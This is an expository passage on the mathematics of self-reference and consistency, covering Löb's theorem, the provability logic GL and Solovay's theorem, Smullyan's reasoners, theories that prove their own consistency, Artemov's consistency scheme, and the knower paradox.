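Even if T could prove its own consistency, that would be no reason to trust it, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it is consistent. The theorem matters more for what one theory can prove about another. Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories, such as set theory, in a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols. But if set theory can't prove its own consistency, no weaker theory can prove it either.

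In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that no one can consistently claim both to see with certainty that a definite list of axioms and rules is correct and that the list contains all of mathematics. Someone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and the axioms don't imply their own consistency. The argument leaves open the possibility that some formal system captures everything human mathematicians can establish, provided they can't see with certainty that all its axioms are correct.

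Adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a consistent theory, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which the second theorem rules out. The new theory also proves its own inconsistency, because any contradiction in PA is a contradiction in every extension of PA. It therefore proves the negation of its own Gödel sentence. This shows that consistency alone was not enough for Gödel's argument, so Rosser had to use a different sentence.

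### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence is true if and only if T doesn't prove it. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is true if and only if T does prove it. The diagonal lemma gives such a sentence, which T proves equivalent to □H. Either answer is consistent with this equivalence, so Gödel's argument doesn't settle the question.

In his answer, published in 1955, Löb showed that for any sentence A, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. T proves □H → H by construction, so T proves H.

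The proof uses a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → A, or informally "if T proves this sentence, then A". Assume that T proves □A → A. Then each of these lines is a theorem of T:

1. S → (□S → A) (diagonal lemma)
2. □S → □(□S → A) (from 1, by D1 and D2)
3. □S → (□□S → □A) (from 2, by D2)
4. □S → □□S (D3)
5. □S → □A (from 3 and 4)
6. □A → A (assumption)
7. □S → A (from 5 and 6)
8. S (from 7, by the diagonal lemma)
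9. □S (from 8, by D1)
10. A (from 7 and 9)

The argument resembles a well-known paradox, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* illustrates with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning proves the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true", which arithmetic can't define, with "provable". This removes the paradox because T can't generally infer A from □A. The proof needs that step once, at line 6, where it is assumed for one particular A.

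For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who trusts PA will accept "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" without knowing whether the conjecture is true or whether PA proves it. PA itself proves this conditional only if it proves the conjecture, in which case the conditional is trivial, because anything implies a theorem. In general, PA proves a conditional of this form only for sentences it also proves.

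The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses T's consistency, so if T proves that it is consistent, Löb's theorem implies that T proves ⊥.

### What PA proves about itself

PA can still prove a good deal about its own proofs. By D1, whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is a theorem. But it never proves that a sentence is not a theorem, even when the sentence is obviously false. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, so if any sentence is unprovable, PA is consistent. PA can carry out this inference, so if it proved ¬□A for even one sentence A, it would also prove its own consistency.

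PA also proves its own version of the second theorem: if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove that it is. In symbols, this is ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. It follows from a version of Löb's theorem that PA can prove,

□(□A → A) → □A.

Substituting ⊥ for A gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥, and the contrapositive is ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. So PA can prove that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, but it can't prove that the condition holds.

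PA comes even closer with its finite fragments. It has infinitely many axioms because induction provides a separate one for each formula. Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1952 that, for any finite set F of these axioms, PA proves that F is consistent. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences, but for each level of the hierarchy, some formula defines truth for sentences up to that level. The finitely many axioms in F all lie below some level. PA can prove a standard result in proof theory that any proof of "0 = 1" from F can be rewritten so that no line goes above a fixed level. PA then shows by induction that every line of the rewritten proof is true. Since "0 = 1" isn't true, F doesn't prove it.

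Every proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so a contradiction in PA would already be a contradiction in some finite fragment. Let F₁ contain PA's first axiom, F₂ its first two, and so on. For each fragment, PA has a separate proof that the fragment is consistent, and these proofs use truth definitions from higher and higher levels. PA has no single proof that "for every n, Fₙ is consistent", because that would be a proof of PA's consistency.

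PA even proves "for every n, PA proves that Fₙ is consistent", because the same method produces the proof for each n. Deriving "for every n, Fₙ is consistent" from this requires the further assumption that what PA proves about each n is true. PA can't prove that assumption, just as it can't prove □A → A for sentences A that it doesn't prove. The result about fragments also shows that no finite set of PA's theorems can serve as axioms for all of PA, because PA would then prove its own consistency.

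### The logic GL

Most of these arguments use only the three derivability conditions, Löb's theorem and ordinary propositional logic. They never look inside A, so we can treat the box as a logical operator in its own right and study its laws separately. The resulting logic is GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters p, q and so on, ⊥, the propositional connectives and □. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies and all formulas of these two forms:

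- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

It has two rules: from A and A → B, infer B, and from A, infer □A. The principle □A → □□A doesn't need its own axiom because it follows from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that the second axiom first appeared in this form in 1963, in Timothy Smiley's paper on the logical basis of ethics.

We read a GL formula as arithmetic by replacing each letter with any arithmetical sentence and each box with PA's provability predicate. Conditions D1 and D2, together with the formalised Löb's theorem, guarantee that every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA under every such replacement.

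Formulas of GL can also be read as true or false at points called worlds. A Kripke model consists of worlds, arrows between them, and a choice of which letters are true at each world. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world its arrows lead to. In 1971, Krister Segerberg proved that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every Kripke model whose worlds form a finite tree, with arrows from each world to all the worlds above it and no others.

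We can use such a tree to test □p ∨ □¬p, where ∨ means "or". In arithmetic, the formula means that PA decides the sentence p. Let world 1 have arrows to worlds 2 and 3, which have no arrows of their own, and let p be true only at world 2.

| World | Arrows to | p | □p | □¬p | □p ∨ □¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | none | true | true | true | true |
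| 3 | none | false | true | true | true |

At world 1, □p is false because p is false at world 3, and □¬p is false because p is true at world 2. At worlds 2 and 3, every formula of the form □A is true, since there are no further worlds to check. Even □⊥ is true there, so these worlds behave like situations in which PA is inconsistent. The formula fails at world 1, so GL doesn't prove it.

For any formula, a program can search the trees up to a depth set by the formula's length and report whether one of them makes the formula false. GL is therefore decidable, although PA is not. The memory needed to decide GL grows only polynomially with the formula's length, and deciding GL is as hard as any problem that can be solved in polynomial memory.

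### Solovay's theorem

In 1976, Robert Solovay proved that GL includes every law that PA proves about its own provability. That is, if every arithmetical reading of a formula is a theorem of PA, then GL proves the formula. For any formula that GL doesn't prove, he used a tree on which it fails to construct arithmetical sentences. Replacing the formula's variables with these sentences gives a reading that PA doesn't prove.

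We can illustrate this with the three-world tree above by adding a starting point, 0, with arrows to worlds 1, 2 and 3. We then write a program that starts at 0 and searches through all the proofs in PA. Whenever it finds a proof that it will not come to rest at some world w, it moves to w if there is an arrow to w from its current position. The recursion theorem lets the program refer to its own behaviour in this way. All the arrows lead up the tree, so the program can move only a few times and must come to rest somewhere.

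The program never leaves world 0. If it did, it would come to rest at a world it had moved to only because PA proved that it wouldn't rest there. PA would then have proved a falsehood, but we are assuming that PA is sound. If PA proved that the program won't rest at world 1, the program would find the proof and move there, which we have just ruled out. So PA doesn't prove this, and it remains consistent if we add the false assumption that the program rests at 1.

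Let S, the replacement for p, be the sentence "the program comes to rest at world 2". From the assumption that the program rests at 1, PA can derive that PA proves neither S nor ¬S. A proof of ¬S would have moved the program from 1 to 2. A proof of S would give a proof that the program doesn't rest at 3, and that proof would have moved it to 3. The program would still find such a proof after reaching 1, because every theorem has infinitely many proofs. So PA can derive from the assumption that □S ∨ □¬S is false, and since the assumption is consistent with PA, PA doesn't prove it. For other trees, each letter becomes the statement that the program rests at one of the worlds where that letter is true.

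Solovay's program depends on self-reference, but *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) proves the theorem without it. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that a sentence that refers to itself only inside a box is provably equivalent in GL to one that doesn't refer to itself, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent.

| p is equivalent to | Solution without self-reference | Informal reading of the solution |
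|---|---|---|
| ¬□p (Gödel) | ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent |
| □p (Henkin) | ¬⊥ | a trivial truth |
| □¬p | □⊥ | PA is inconsistent |
| □p → q (Löb) | □q → q | if PA proves q, then q |

The same logic applies to many other theories. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) states Solovay's theorem for every theory that has a checkable set of axioms, proves no false Sigma-1 sentence and includes a fragment of PA with exponentiation and limited induction. This covers PA, and also set theory if it proves no false Sigma-1 sentence. PA and set theory differ greatly in what they prove about numbers and sets, but provability in each obeys the same propositional laws, so GL can't be used to compare the strength of two such provers.

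The result also holds only for propositional logic. If formulas may contain "for all x" and "there is an x", the set of laws that PA can prove is no longer computably enumerable. Valery Vardanyan showed in 1986 that this set is as complex as any set at the Pi-2 level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

### Laws that are true but not provable

Some laws of provability are true under every arithmetical reading, but PA does not prove all of those readings. The simplest is ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent. Another is □□⊥ → □⊥, which means that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then it is inconsistent. If PA proved the second law, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove □⊥, which is false.

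Solovay found a second logic, GLS, that contains exactly these always-true laws. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) presents it alongside his first theorem. The axioms of GLS are the theorems of GL together with every formula of the form □A → A. Its only rule is to infer B from A and A → B. GLS omits GL's other rule, which infers □A from A, because that rule would lead from □⊥ → ⊥, which is true, to □(□⊥ → ⊥), the false statement that PA proves its own consistency. GL's axioms would then give □⊥, and □⊥ → ⊥ would give ⊥.

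GLS is decidable too, because Solovay also showed how to reduce it to GL. GLS proves a formula A exactly when GL proves that the conditionals □B → B, one for each part of A of the form □B, together imply A. For ¬□⊥, the only conditional is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so ¬□⊥ is in GLS. For □p ∨ □¬p, the conditionals are □p → p and □¬p → ¬p. Both boxes are false at world 1 of the earlier tree, so both conditionals are true there but □p ∨ □¬p is false. This formula therefore isn't in GLS either, as expected, since PA leaves some sentences undecided.

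The difference between the logics shows precisely what an observer gains by trusting PA. Someone who assumes PA is sound can use GLS to work out every propositional law of PA's provability, including the ones PA can't prove. But GLS only describes what PA can prove, not what the observer can.

### Reasoners with beliefs

Smullyan restated these theorems in terms of people and their beliefs in his 1986 paper *Logicians who reason about themselves* and developed the idea in *Forever Undecided*. He writes Bp for "the reasoner believes, or will believe, p". The reasoners never die or forget, and the book grades them by what they believe about their own beliefs:

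- A reasoner of type 1 believes all tautologies, and believes q whenever he believes both p and p → q.
- Type 2 adds the belief that his own beliefs are closed under this rule.
- Type 3 is also "normal": if he believes p, he believes that he believes p.
- Type 4 also believes that he is normal, so he believes Bp → BBp for every p.

When "proves" replaces "believes", normality becomes D1, the condition added at type 2 becomes D2, and the condition added at type 4 becomes D3. *Forever Undecided* shows that a type 5 is unnecessary, because a reasoner of type 4 already believes everything required to know that he is of type 4.

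The reasoners visit an island where everyone is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native's statement is therefore true if and only if he is a knight, which provides the self-reference that the diagonal lemma provides in arithmetic. Suppose a visitor of type 4 believes these rules and believes that he himself is consistent, and a native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor can then reason as follows. "If I ever believe that he is a knight, I'll believe what he said, that I never will. But I'll also believe that I do believe it, so I'll be inconsistent. Since I am consistent, I'll never believe that he is a knight. That is what he said, so he is a knight." The visitor now believes that the native is a knight, so by his own argument he is inconsistent. His belief in his own consistency has led to his inconsistency,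 which is the second incompleteness theorem applied to reasoners.

For Löb's theorem, suppose the native instead says, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, it will rain tomorrow." The visitor has no evidence about the weather, but he trusts his own judgement enough to believe that if he ever believes it will rain tomorrow, it will. He then reasons as in the ten lines of Löb's proof. If he came to believe that the native is a knight, he would believe what the native said, and he would also believe that he believed the native to be a knight. He would therefore believe that it will rain tomorrow, and he trusts that if he believes this, it will. So what the native said is true, and the native is a knight. The visitor now believes that the native is a knight, knows that he believes it, and concludes that it will rain tomorrow.

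The same argument shows that if the visitor trusts himself in this way on any subject, not just the weather, a native can lead him to the corresponding belief. Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if he believes that all his beliefs are true, and modest if he believes Bp → p only when he already believes p. Löb's theorem implies that a reasoner of type 4 with enough self-referential sentences must be modest, so a conceited one will end up believing everything.

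Smullyan defines a reasoner of type G as one of type 4 who also believes B(Bp → p) → Bp for every p, which is the Löb axiom of GL. Such a reasoner is modest, meaning that he believes p whenever he believes Bp → p. A reasoner is stable if he believes p whenever he believes that he believes p. According to *Forever Undecided*, a consistent and stable reasoner of type G can never decide whether he is consistent. If he believed he was consistent, his modesty would make him inconsistent, and if he believed he was inconsistent, his stability would also make him inconsistent. Similarly, PA can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, assuming it is sound.

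Unlike PA, the visitor can escape by doubting the rules of the island, because the native's statement then no longer gives him a sentence equivalent to a claim about his own beliefs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that most standard logics of knowledge and belief have a similar problem. These logics usually include "if I know p, then p is true" and "if I know p, then I know that I know p". If they also had, for every q, a sentence equivalent to "if I know this sentence, then q", Löb's proof would make every q known. Logicians can reply that their languages contain no such sentences, but Ahrenbach considers excluding them too restrictive for humanlike agents and points out that logics of common knowledge already use self-reference.

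That example is weaker than it looks. "q is common knowledge" is equivalent to "q is true, and everyone knows this whole statement". Unlike Löb's sentence, this statement doesn't refer to itself in the "if" part of a conditional. Standard logics of common knowledge have models, so this kind of self-reference doesn't make them inconsistent. Ahrenbach's objection does apply once the agent's language includes arithmetic and a predicate for its own knowledge, because the diagonal lemma then guarantees a Löb sentence for every q.

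## Weaker provers that can prove their own consistency

The second incompleteness theorem applies to theories that can code their own proofs and meet the three derivability conditions. A weaker theory may not meet these requirements, and Gödel's argument then doesn't stop it from proving its own consistency. Some weak theories can't even express their own consistency. Others can prove it, but can't prove some very simple facts about numbers.

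### Addition without multiplication

Presburger arithmetic keeps PA's axioms for addition and its induction axioms for formulas without multiplication. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger proved that the theory is complete and that a program can decide which sentences are its theorems.

His method removes quantifiers one at a time. "There is a y such that x = y + y" means x is even, so we can replace it with "x leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2". "There is a y between x and z" becomes "x + 1 < z". Once the language can mention remainders on division by each fixed number, every formula has an equivalent without quantifiers. A sentence then reduces to claims like "7 < 5 + 4", which a program can check. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that any program for deciding these sentences can be very slow, with a worst-case running time that grows at least doubly exponentially with the length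 of the sentence.

The same method shows what the language can't express. A formula about x without quantifiers can only compare multiples of x with fixed numbers and mention remainders. Once x is large enough, the comparisons no longer change, so the numbers that satisfy the formula follow a repeating pattern from then on. In the numbering used earlier, the codes of the variables are 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on. The gaps between them keep growing, so no formula of Presburger arithmetic defines even the set of variables. Changing the numbering wouldn't help, because by the four-way theorem a sound and complete theory can't define both substitution and its own theorems. PA can formalise Presburger's method and so prove that Presburger arithmetic is consistent, but Presburger arithmetic can't state this claim because it can't code its own proofs.

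### Willard's self-verifying theories

From the 1990s onwards, the logician Dan Willard constructed theories that can code their own proofs and prove their own consistency. These theories are weak in an unusual way. PA proves that successor (adding 1), addition and multiplication are total, meaning that they have a value for every input. According to Pakhomov's *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019), some of Willard's theories can't prove this even for successor.

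Such a theory includes neither the Pi-2 statement that every number has a successor nor its negation. It can still express statements about sums and products. It treats "x + y = z" as a relation between three numbers, equivalent to "z − x = y" when z is at least x, without assuming that a suitable z always exists. It can also include all of PA's Pi-1 theorems in a suitable translation.

Willard's theories prove their own consistency from an axiom that amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms, including this one". The diagonal lemma makes this self-reference possible. We could add the same kind of axiom to PA, but the new theory would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. The difficult part of Willard's work was showing that his weaker theories remain consistent with the axiom.

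Gödel's argument fails for these theories because it relies on D2 and D3, which require that if certain proofs exist, certain longer ones do too. By D3, for example, if there is a proof of A, there is also a proof that A is provable. The longer proof has a larger code number, and a theory that can't prove that every number has a successor has no general way to show that this larger number exists.

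A theory can fail the derivability conditions and still be unable to prove its own consistency. Robinson's arithmetic Q, which is roughly PA without induction, is too weak to meet the conditions in the usual way. Pavel Pudlák nevertheless proved in 1985 that no consistent, computably enumerable extension of Q proves its own consistency. As Pakhomov explains, Pudlák showed that any exception would yield another consistent theory that meets the conditions and proves its own consistency, which is impossible. His technique requires successor to be total, so it doesn't apply to theories without that assumption.

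Willard also found exceptions that use a different notion of proof. An ordinary proof may establish A and A → B, then combine them to get B. A semantic tableau instead starts from the negation of the sentence to be proved and breaks it into simpler parts until every possibility contains a contradiction. It never uses an intermediate result like A. Every theorem with an ordinary proof also has a tableau proof, but the tableau may be enormously longer. A weak theory may therefore prove that no tableau yields a contradiction, but not that no ordinary proof does.

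A theory that uses tableaux proofs can prove that addition is total and still prove its own consistency. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) is one of Willard's many papers on such theories. But *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that they can't prove their own consistency if they also prove that multiplication is total.

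The reason is that multiplication can make numbers grow much faster than addition can. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives a number with n + 2 binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with 2ⁿ + 1. With multiplication, a short proof can therefore establish the existence of numbers far too long to write out in a proof of that length, which is enough for a version of Gödel's argument to work.

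| Operations the theory proves total | Kind of proof | Can it prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| not even successor | ordinary | some theories can |
| successor | ordinary | not if it is consistent |
| addition, but not multiplication | tableau | some theories can |
| multiplication | tableau | Willard's theories no longer can |

Small changes to the definition of proof can affect whether a theory can prove its own consistency. *A Detailed Examination* gives a set of axioms, Ax-3, and shows that no consistent theory that includes them can prove its own consistency for tableaux. Yet some extension of Ax-3 proves its own consistency for Herbrand-style proofs, which derive a contradiction from particular instances of the axioms. Some tableaux are exponentially shorter than the corresponding Herbrand-style proofs, so ruling out contradictions among tableaux of a given length is a stronger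 claim than ruling them out among Herbrand-style proofs of the same length.

### Pakhomov's set theory

Willard's theories assume their own consistency as an axiom. They are evidence about what is logically possible, but the axiom gives no one a reason to believe that they are consistent. Pakhomov's theory has no axiom about its own proofs, but it still proves its own consistency, using the ordinary notion of proof.

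The theory describes sets arranged in levels. V₀ is empty, and each later level contains all subsets of the one before, so the first six levels have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. The axioms are:

- Sets with the same members are equal.
- Any part of a set that a formula can define is also a set.
- For every set x, there is a lowest level that includes all of x's members.
- The number 0 exists, the number 1 exists, and so on, with a separate axiom for each number. The number n is the set of all smaller numbers.

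The axioms do not include the claim that every number has a successor. Any finite selection of them involves only finitely many named numbers, so some finite level satisfies the whole selection, but the complete list has only infinite models.

Suppose that p codes a proof from these axioms. The proof uses only finitely many of them, and some finite model satisfies all the axioms it uses. No contradiction is true in a model, so p doesn't code a proof of one. The model may need as many members as Vₚ, a number given by a tower of exponentials whose height grows with p. Most weak theories can't prove that such a large number exists. But in Pakhomov's theory, p is itself a set, so the axiom about levels provides Vₚ. The theory can therefore prove that the model exists for every p, and so prove its own consistency.

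Pakhomov's full proof goes through elementary arithmetic, a theory with addition, multiplication, exponentiation and limited induction. It first establishes the result for a version of the set theory with classes, classes of classes and so on, because sets near the top level may lack products and other constructions that the argument needs. It also shows that the theory doesn't need its infinite list of numbers, because the other three axioms already prove the consistency of the whole theory.

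The theory's consistency statement covers every p, but the theory can't prove that there is no largest number. In a model with a largest number, the statement covers only codes up to that number. It has its full intended meaning only for someone who also accepts that there are infinitely many numbers.

### Feferman's description of PA's axioms

Even PA can prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency. Any such sentence needs a formula that picks out PA's infinitely many axioms. The usual formula follows the mechanical test for being an axiom. In 1960, Solomon Feferman added a second requirement, that an axiom with code x counts only if all of PA's axioms with codes up to x are consistent together. If PA is consistent, this requirement excludes nothing, so both formulas pick out the same axioms. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* notes that the resulting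 provability predicate is true of exactly the same sentences as the usual one.

PA proves that the axioms in Feferman's description are consistent. A contradiction would use only finitely many of them, with some largest code x. But x meets the description only if the axioms up to x are consistent, so they can't produce a contradiction. PA can also prove that each of its actual axioms meets the description, by Mostowski's result about finite fragments.

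Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2, so it must violate D3. It also requires certain axioms to be consistent, which a finite computation can't generally confirm.

PA can't prove that the two descriptions agree, because it would then prove its own consistency in the usual sense. If PA were inconsistent, Feferman's formula would describe only the axioms up to the point where they become contradictory, and PA's proof would still be correct about those. The proof therefore gives no evidence that PA is consistent, but it does show that the second theorem depends on both a theory's axioms and how they are described.

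### Artemov's consistency scheme

Sergei Artemov first argued in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA does prove its own consistency and that logicians have misread the second theorem. Hilbert's question was whether any actual list of formulas is a proof of a contradiction. Artemov represents the answer as a scheme, an infinite series of sentences which state that 0 doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 doesn't code one, and so on.

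*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines a proof of a scheme as a pair. One part is a program, called a selector, that takes any n and produces a PA-proof of the n-th sentence. The other is a single PA-proof that the selector always succeeds.

Like Mostowski's proof about finite fragments, Artemov's selector relies on truth definitions for limited levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. For each derivation, it uses a level high enough for all the formulas in that derivation. PA proves that this procedure works for every derivation, but it can't prove the single sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1".

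Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that this last step is unnecessary, since mathematicians often prove general claims without it. For example, to prove that the product of any two polynomials is a polynomial, they explain how to calculate its coefficients and how to prove the resulting equation in each case. Artemov also considers the single sentence too strong. PA has models that contain infinitely large "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models, an infinite number satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1, although it doesn't code an actual list of formulas.

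These models explain why PA can't prove the sentence, but they don't show that the sentence means something other than consistency. The sentence is true for the ordinary natural numbers exactly when every sentence in the scheme is. Chow (2019) replied in *Forward*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, that logicians had long known of such constructions. In a second *Forward* message, he wrote that counting a scheme as a statement of consistency is tenable, but he saw nothing new in the idea.

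Anton Freund objected on the same list that the scheme doesn't do what Hilbert wanted from a consistency proof. Suppose PA proves that every number has some property that a program can check. If some number y lacked it, PA could also prove that by calculation, and so would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the general claim is true. PA can carry out this argument from the single sentence but not from the scheme, because y could be any number. In *Provability of Consistency* (2019), Artemov accepted Freund's mathematics but denied that it was relevant, because Hilbert's programme predates the coding of proofs as numbers.

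Heck (2019) raised the most damaging objection in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. A fragment of PA can prove, for every theory T that includes Q, that T proves each sentence in T's consistency scheme. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, and if it is consistent, each sentence in the scheme is true and T can confirm it by calculation. The argument applies even to PA with the added axiom 0 = 1, which is inconsistent.

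Artemov (2026) accepts that a selector can succeed in this trivial way and therefore requires it to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. The formal proof then only confirms that the argument used no assumptions beyond PA. Artemov concedes that judging whether an argument is genuine is informal, but points out that Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgement to exclude formulas like Feferman's. Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) makes the requirement more precise. The selector has to identify the finitely many axioms in a given derivation and use a proof that those axioms are consistent. Grobner constructs such selectors for set theory too, and says that they don't challenge Gödel's theorem.

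Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that a theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T, this statement is a tautology, so the formal part of a selector proof establishes little by itself. The result also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. If it had one, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found this limit independently.

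Artemov's technical point still holds despite these objections. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) calls a selector proof compact if all the proofs it produces use axioms from one finite part of PA. PA can turn any compact proof into a proof of the single sentence, so the second theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency. Artemov (2026) concludes that logic doesn't prevent automated theorem provers or AI systems from verifying themselves. But an inconsistent prover could produce the same kind of formal certificate, so any assurance would have to come from the informal argument behind it.

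### Ruling out short contradictions

Someone worried that PA is inconsistent might settle for knowing that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than n symbols, for some very large n. If PA is consistent, it can prove this for each n by checking every shorter string, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives 20⁹⁹ strings of length 99.

Pudlák found much shorter proofs, whose length grows only as a polynomial in n. They use truth definitions to deal with all the short derivations together. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also showed that the proofs must have length at least about n^ε, for some fixed ε above 0. The argument uses a bounded version of Gödel's sentence, one that is true if and only if it has no proof of length n or less.

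*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives the second incompleteness theorem from this lower bound. If PA proved its own consistency, it could prove each bounded statement by substituting n into the general one. The length of such a proof would grow only with the number of digits in n. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ has 101 digits, while n^ε is 10⁵⁰ for the same n if ε = ½. For large enough n, the proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows.

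These proofs reassure only someone who already trusts PA. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic, Ulphia, who accepts only a weaker system. If a conjecture of Pudlák and others is right, any proof in that system could rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. In that case, she might still have reason to search for longer contradictions.

Pudlák also conjectures that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of PA + Con(PA). Proving his conjecture for all theories of this kind would settle whether P equals NP, so a proof is unlikely to come soon. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA does have polynomial-length proofs for a weaker extension. This extension adds the axiom that the n-th finite fragment of PA is consistent whenever a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at n. PA can't prove that the function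 always has a value, so for PA this is a weaker claim than full consistency.

### A limit that does not depend on coding

All these results about consistency statements require a way to code proofs. In *Finitely Axiomatized Theories Lack Self-Comprehension*, Pakhomov and Visser (2021) prove a related limit whose statement mentions neither coding nor arithmetic. Let T be any consistent theory with finitely many axioms, and let PC(T) be T together with classes of T's objects. For every property definable by a formula that quantifies only over T's objects, PC(T) has a class of exactly the objects with that property. T interprets PC(T) if some translation turns every axiom of PC(T) into a theorem of T. Pakhomov and Visser prove that T can't do this if the translation has to represent each object or class by a single object of T.

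A small example shows why the theorem is plausible. Suppose T's only axiom is that there are exactly three objects. PC(T) then has three objects and eight classes, and three objects can't represent eleven things. But three objects form 27 ordered triples, so the theorem would be false if triples could be used to represent the eleven things.

Counting isn't enough for theories with infinite models, so Pakhomov and Visser use a different argument, which relies on coding even though the theorem doesn't mention it. They show that if T could interpret PC(T), it could simulate a version of itself that has enough sets to code finite sequences. With classes added, that version could interpret a weak arithmetic together with a statement of consistency, and the ordinary second incompleteness theorem then leads to a contradiction.

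The theorem also implies a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for very weak theories. A refinement of the proof of Gödel's completeness theorem shows that a weak arithmetic with the added axiom "T is consistent" can interpret PC(T). If T could interpret this arithmetic using single objects, it could therefore interpret PC(T), which is impossible. The theorem covers only theories with finitely many axioms, so it doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic or Pakhomov's set theory, neither of which has a finite set of axioms.

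## Machines that know things about their own knowledge

Although a theory can prove falsehoods, a reasoner can know only what is true. Philosophers call this property of knowledge factivity. It seems to be part of what "know" means, so one would expect a competent reasoner to know that its own knowledge is factive. The corresponding principle for provers is □A → A, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it only for sentences A that it also proves. A reasoner that knows its own factivity therefore has a kind of self-knowledge that PA lacks, but it must do without some other kind.

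### The knower paradox

In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed that factivity leads to a contradiction if a reasoner can refer to its own knowledge too freely. They were studying the puzzle of a teacher who announces a surprise examination, which they reduced to a single self-referential sentence.

Suppose a language has a predicate K(x) that is true of exactly the codes of the sentences a reasoner knows. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is equivalent to "the reasoner does not know D". If the reasoner knew D, then D would be true by factivity, so the reasoner would not know D. Hence the reasoner does not know D. But that is equivalent to D, so we have proved D. The reasoner can follow the same proof, so it does know D, which is a contradiction.

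In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern gives a general form of the result, which he credits to John Myhill and Montague. Let T be any theory that includes Robinson's arithmetic and has a predicate K. If T proves "K(A) → A" for every sentence A, and also proves K(A) whenever it proves A, then T is inconsistent. PA's provability predicate meets the second requirement (D1) but not the first. Kaplan and Montague needed even less, assuming only that the reasoner knows one particular instance of factivity and knows what follows from it.

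### Epistemic arithmetic

We can avoid the paradox by changing the grammar of K. In epistemic arithmetic, K is an operator that goes directly in front of a formula, as "not" does, so we can write K(2 + 2 = 4) or ¬K(0 = 1). We can't write "K holds of the sentence with code sub(x, x)", so the diagonal lemma no longer produces D. The language also can't express "everything I know is true" in a single sentence, so it needs a separate axiom of factivity for each formula.

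Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, lists four groups of axioms for K:

- **K1.** KA, whenever A is a truth of logic.
- **K2.** If K(A → B) and KA, then KB.
- **K3.** KA → A.
- **K4.** KA → KKA.

The system contains the axioms of PA as well, with induction extended to formulas that contain K. It also contains each of these axioms with a K in front. The reasoner therefore knows arithmetic and the laws of its own knowledge, including K(KA → A) for every A. K2 and K4 correspond to the derivability conditions D2 and D3, but K3 has no counterpart in PA.

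K1 is an extravagant assumption because, as Koellner points out, most truths of logic contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. He accepts K1 because he wants to test arguments that human minds surpass machines, and an argument that fails even for a reasoner this powerful also fails for weaker ones.

### Knowing which machine one is

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, Benacerraf (2003) argues that Gödel's theorems typically refute a combination of philosophical views, and that deciding which view to give up takes further argument. One easily overlooked view is that if I am a machine, I can know which machine I am. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, Shapiro (2006) agrees with another contributor to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list that Benacerraf exposed this as a hidden assumption in arguments against mechanism. Without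 it, I might be a machine and have no way of knowing which one.

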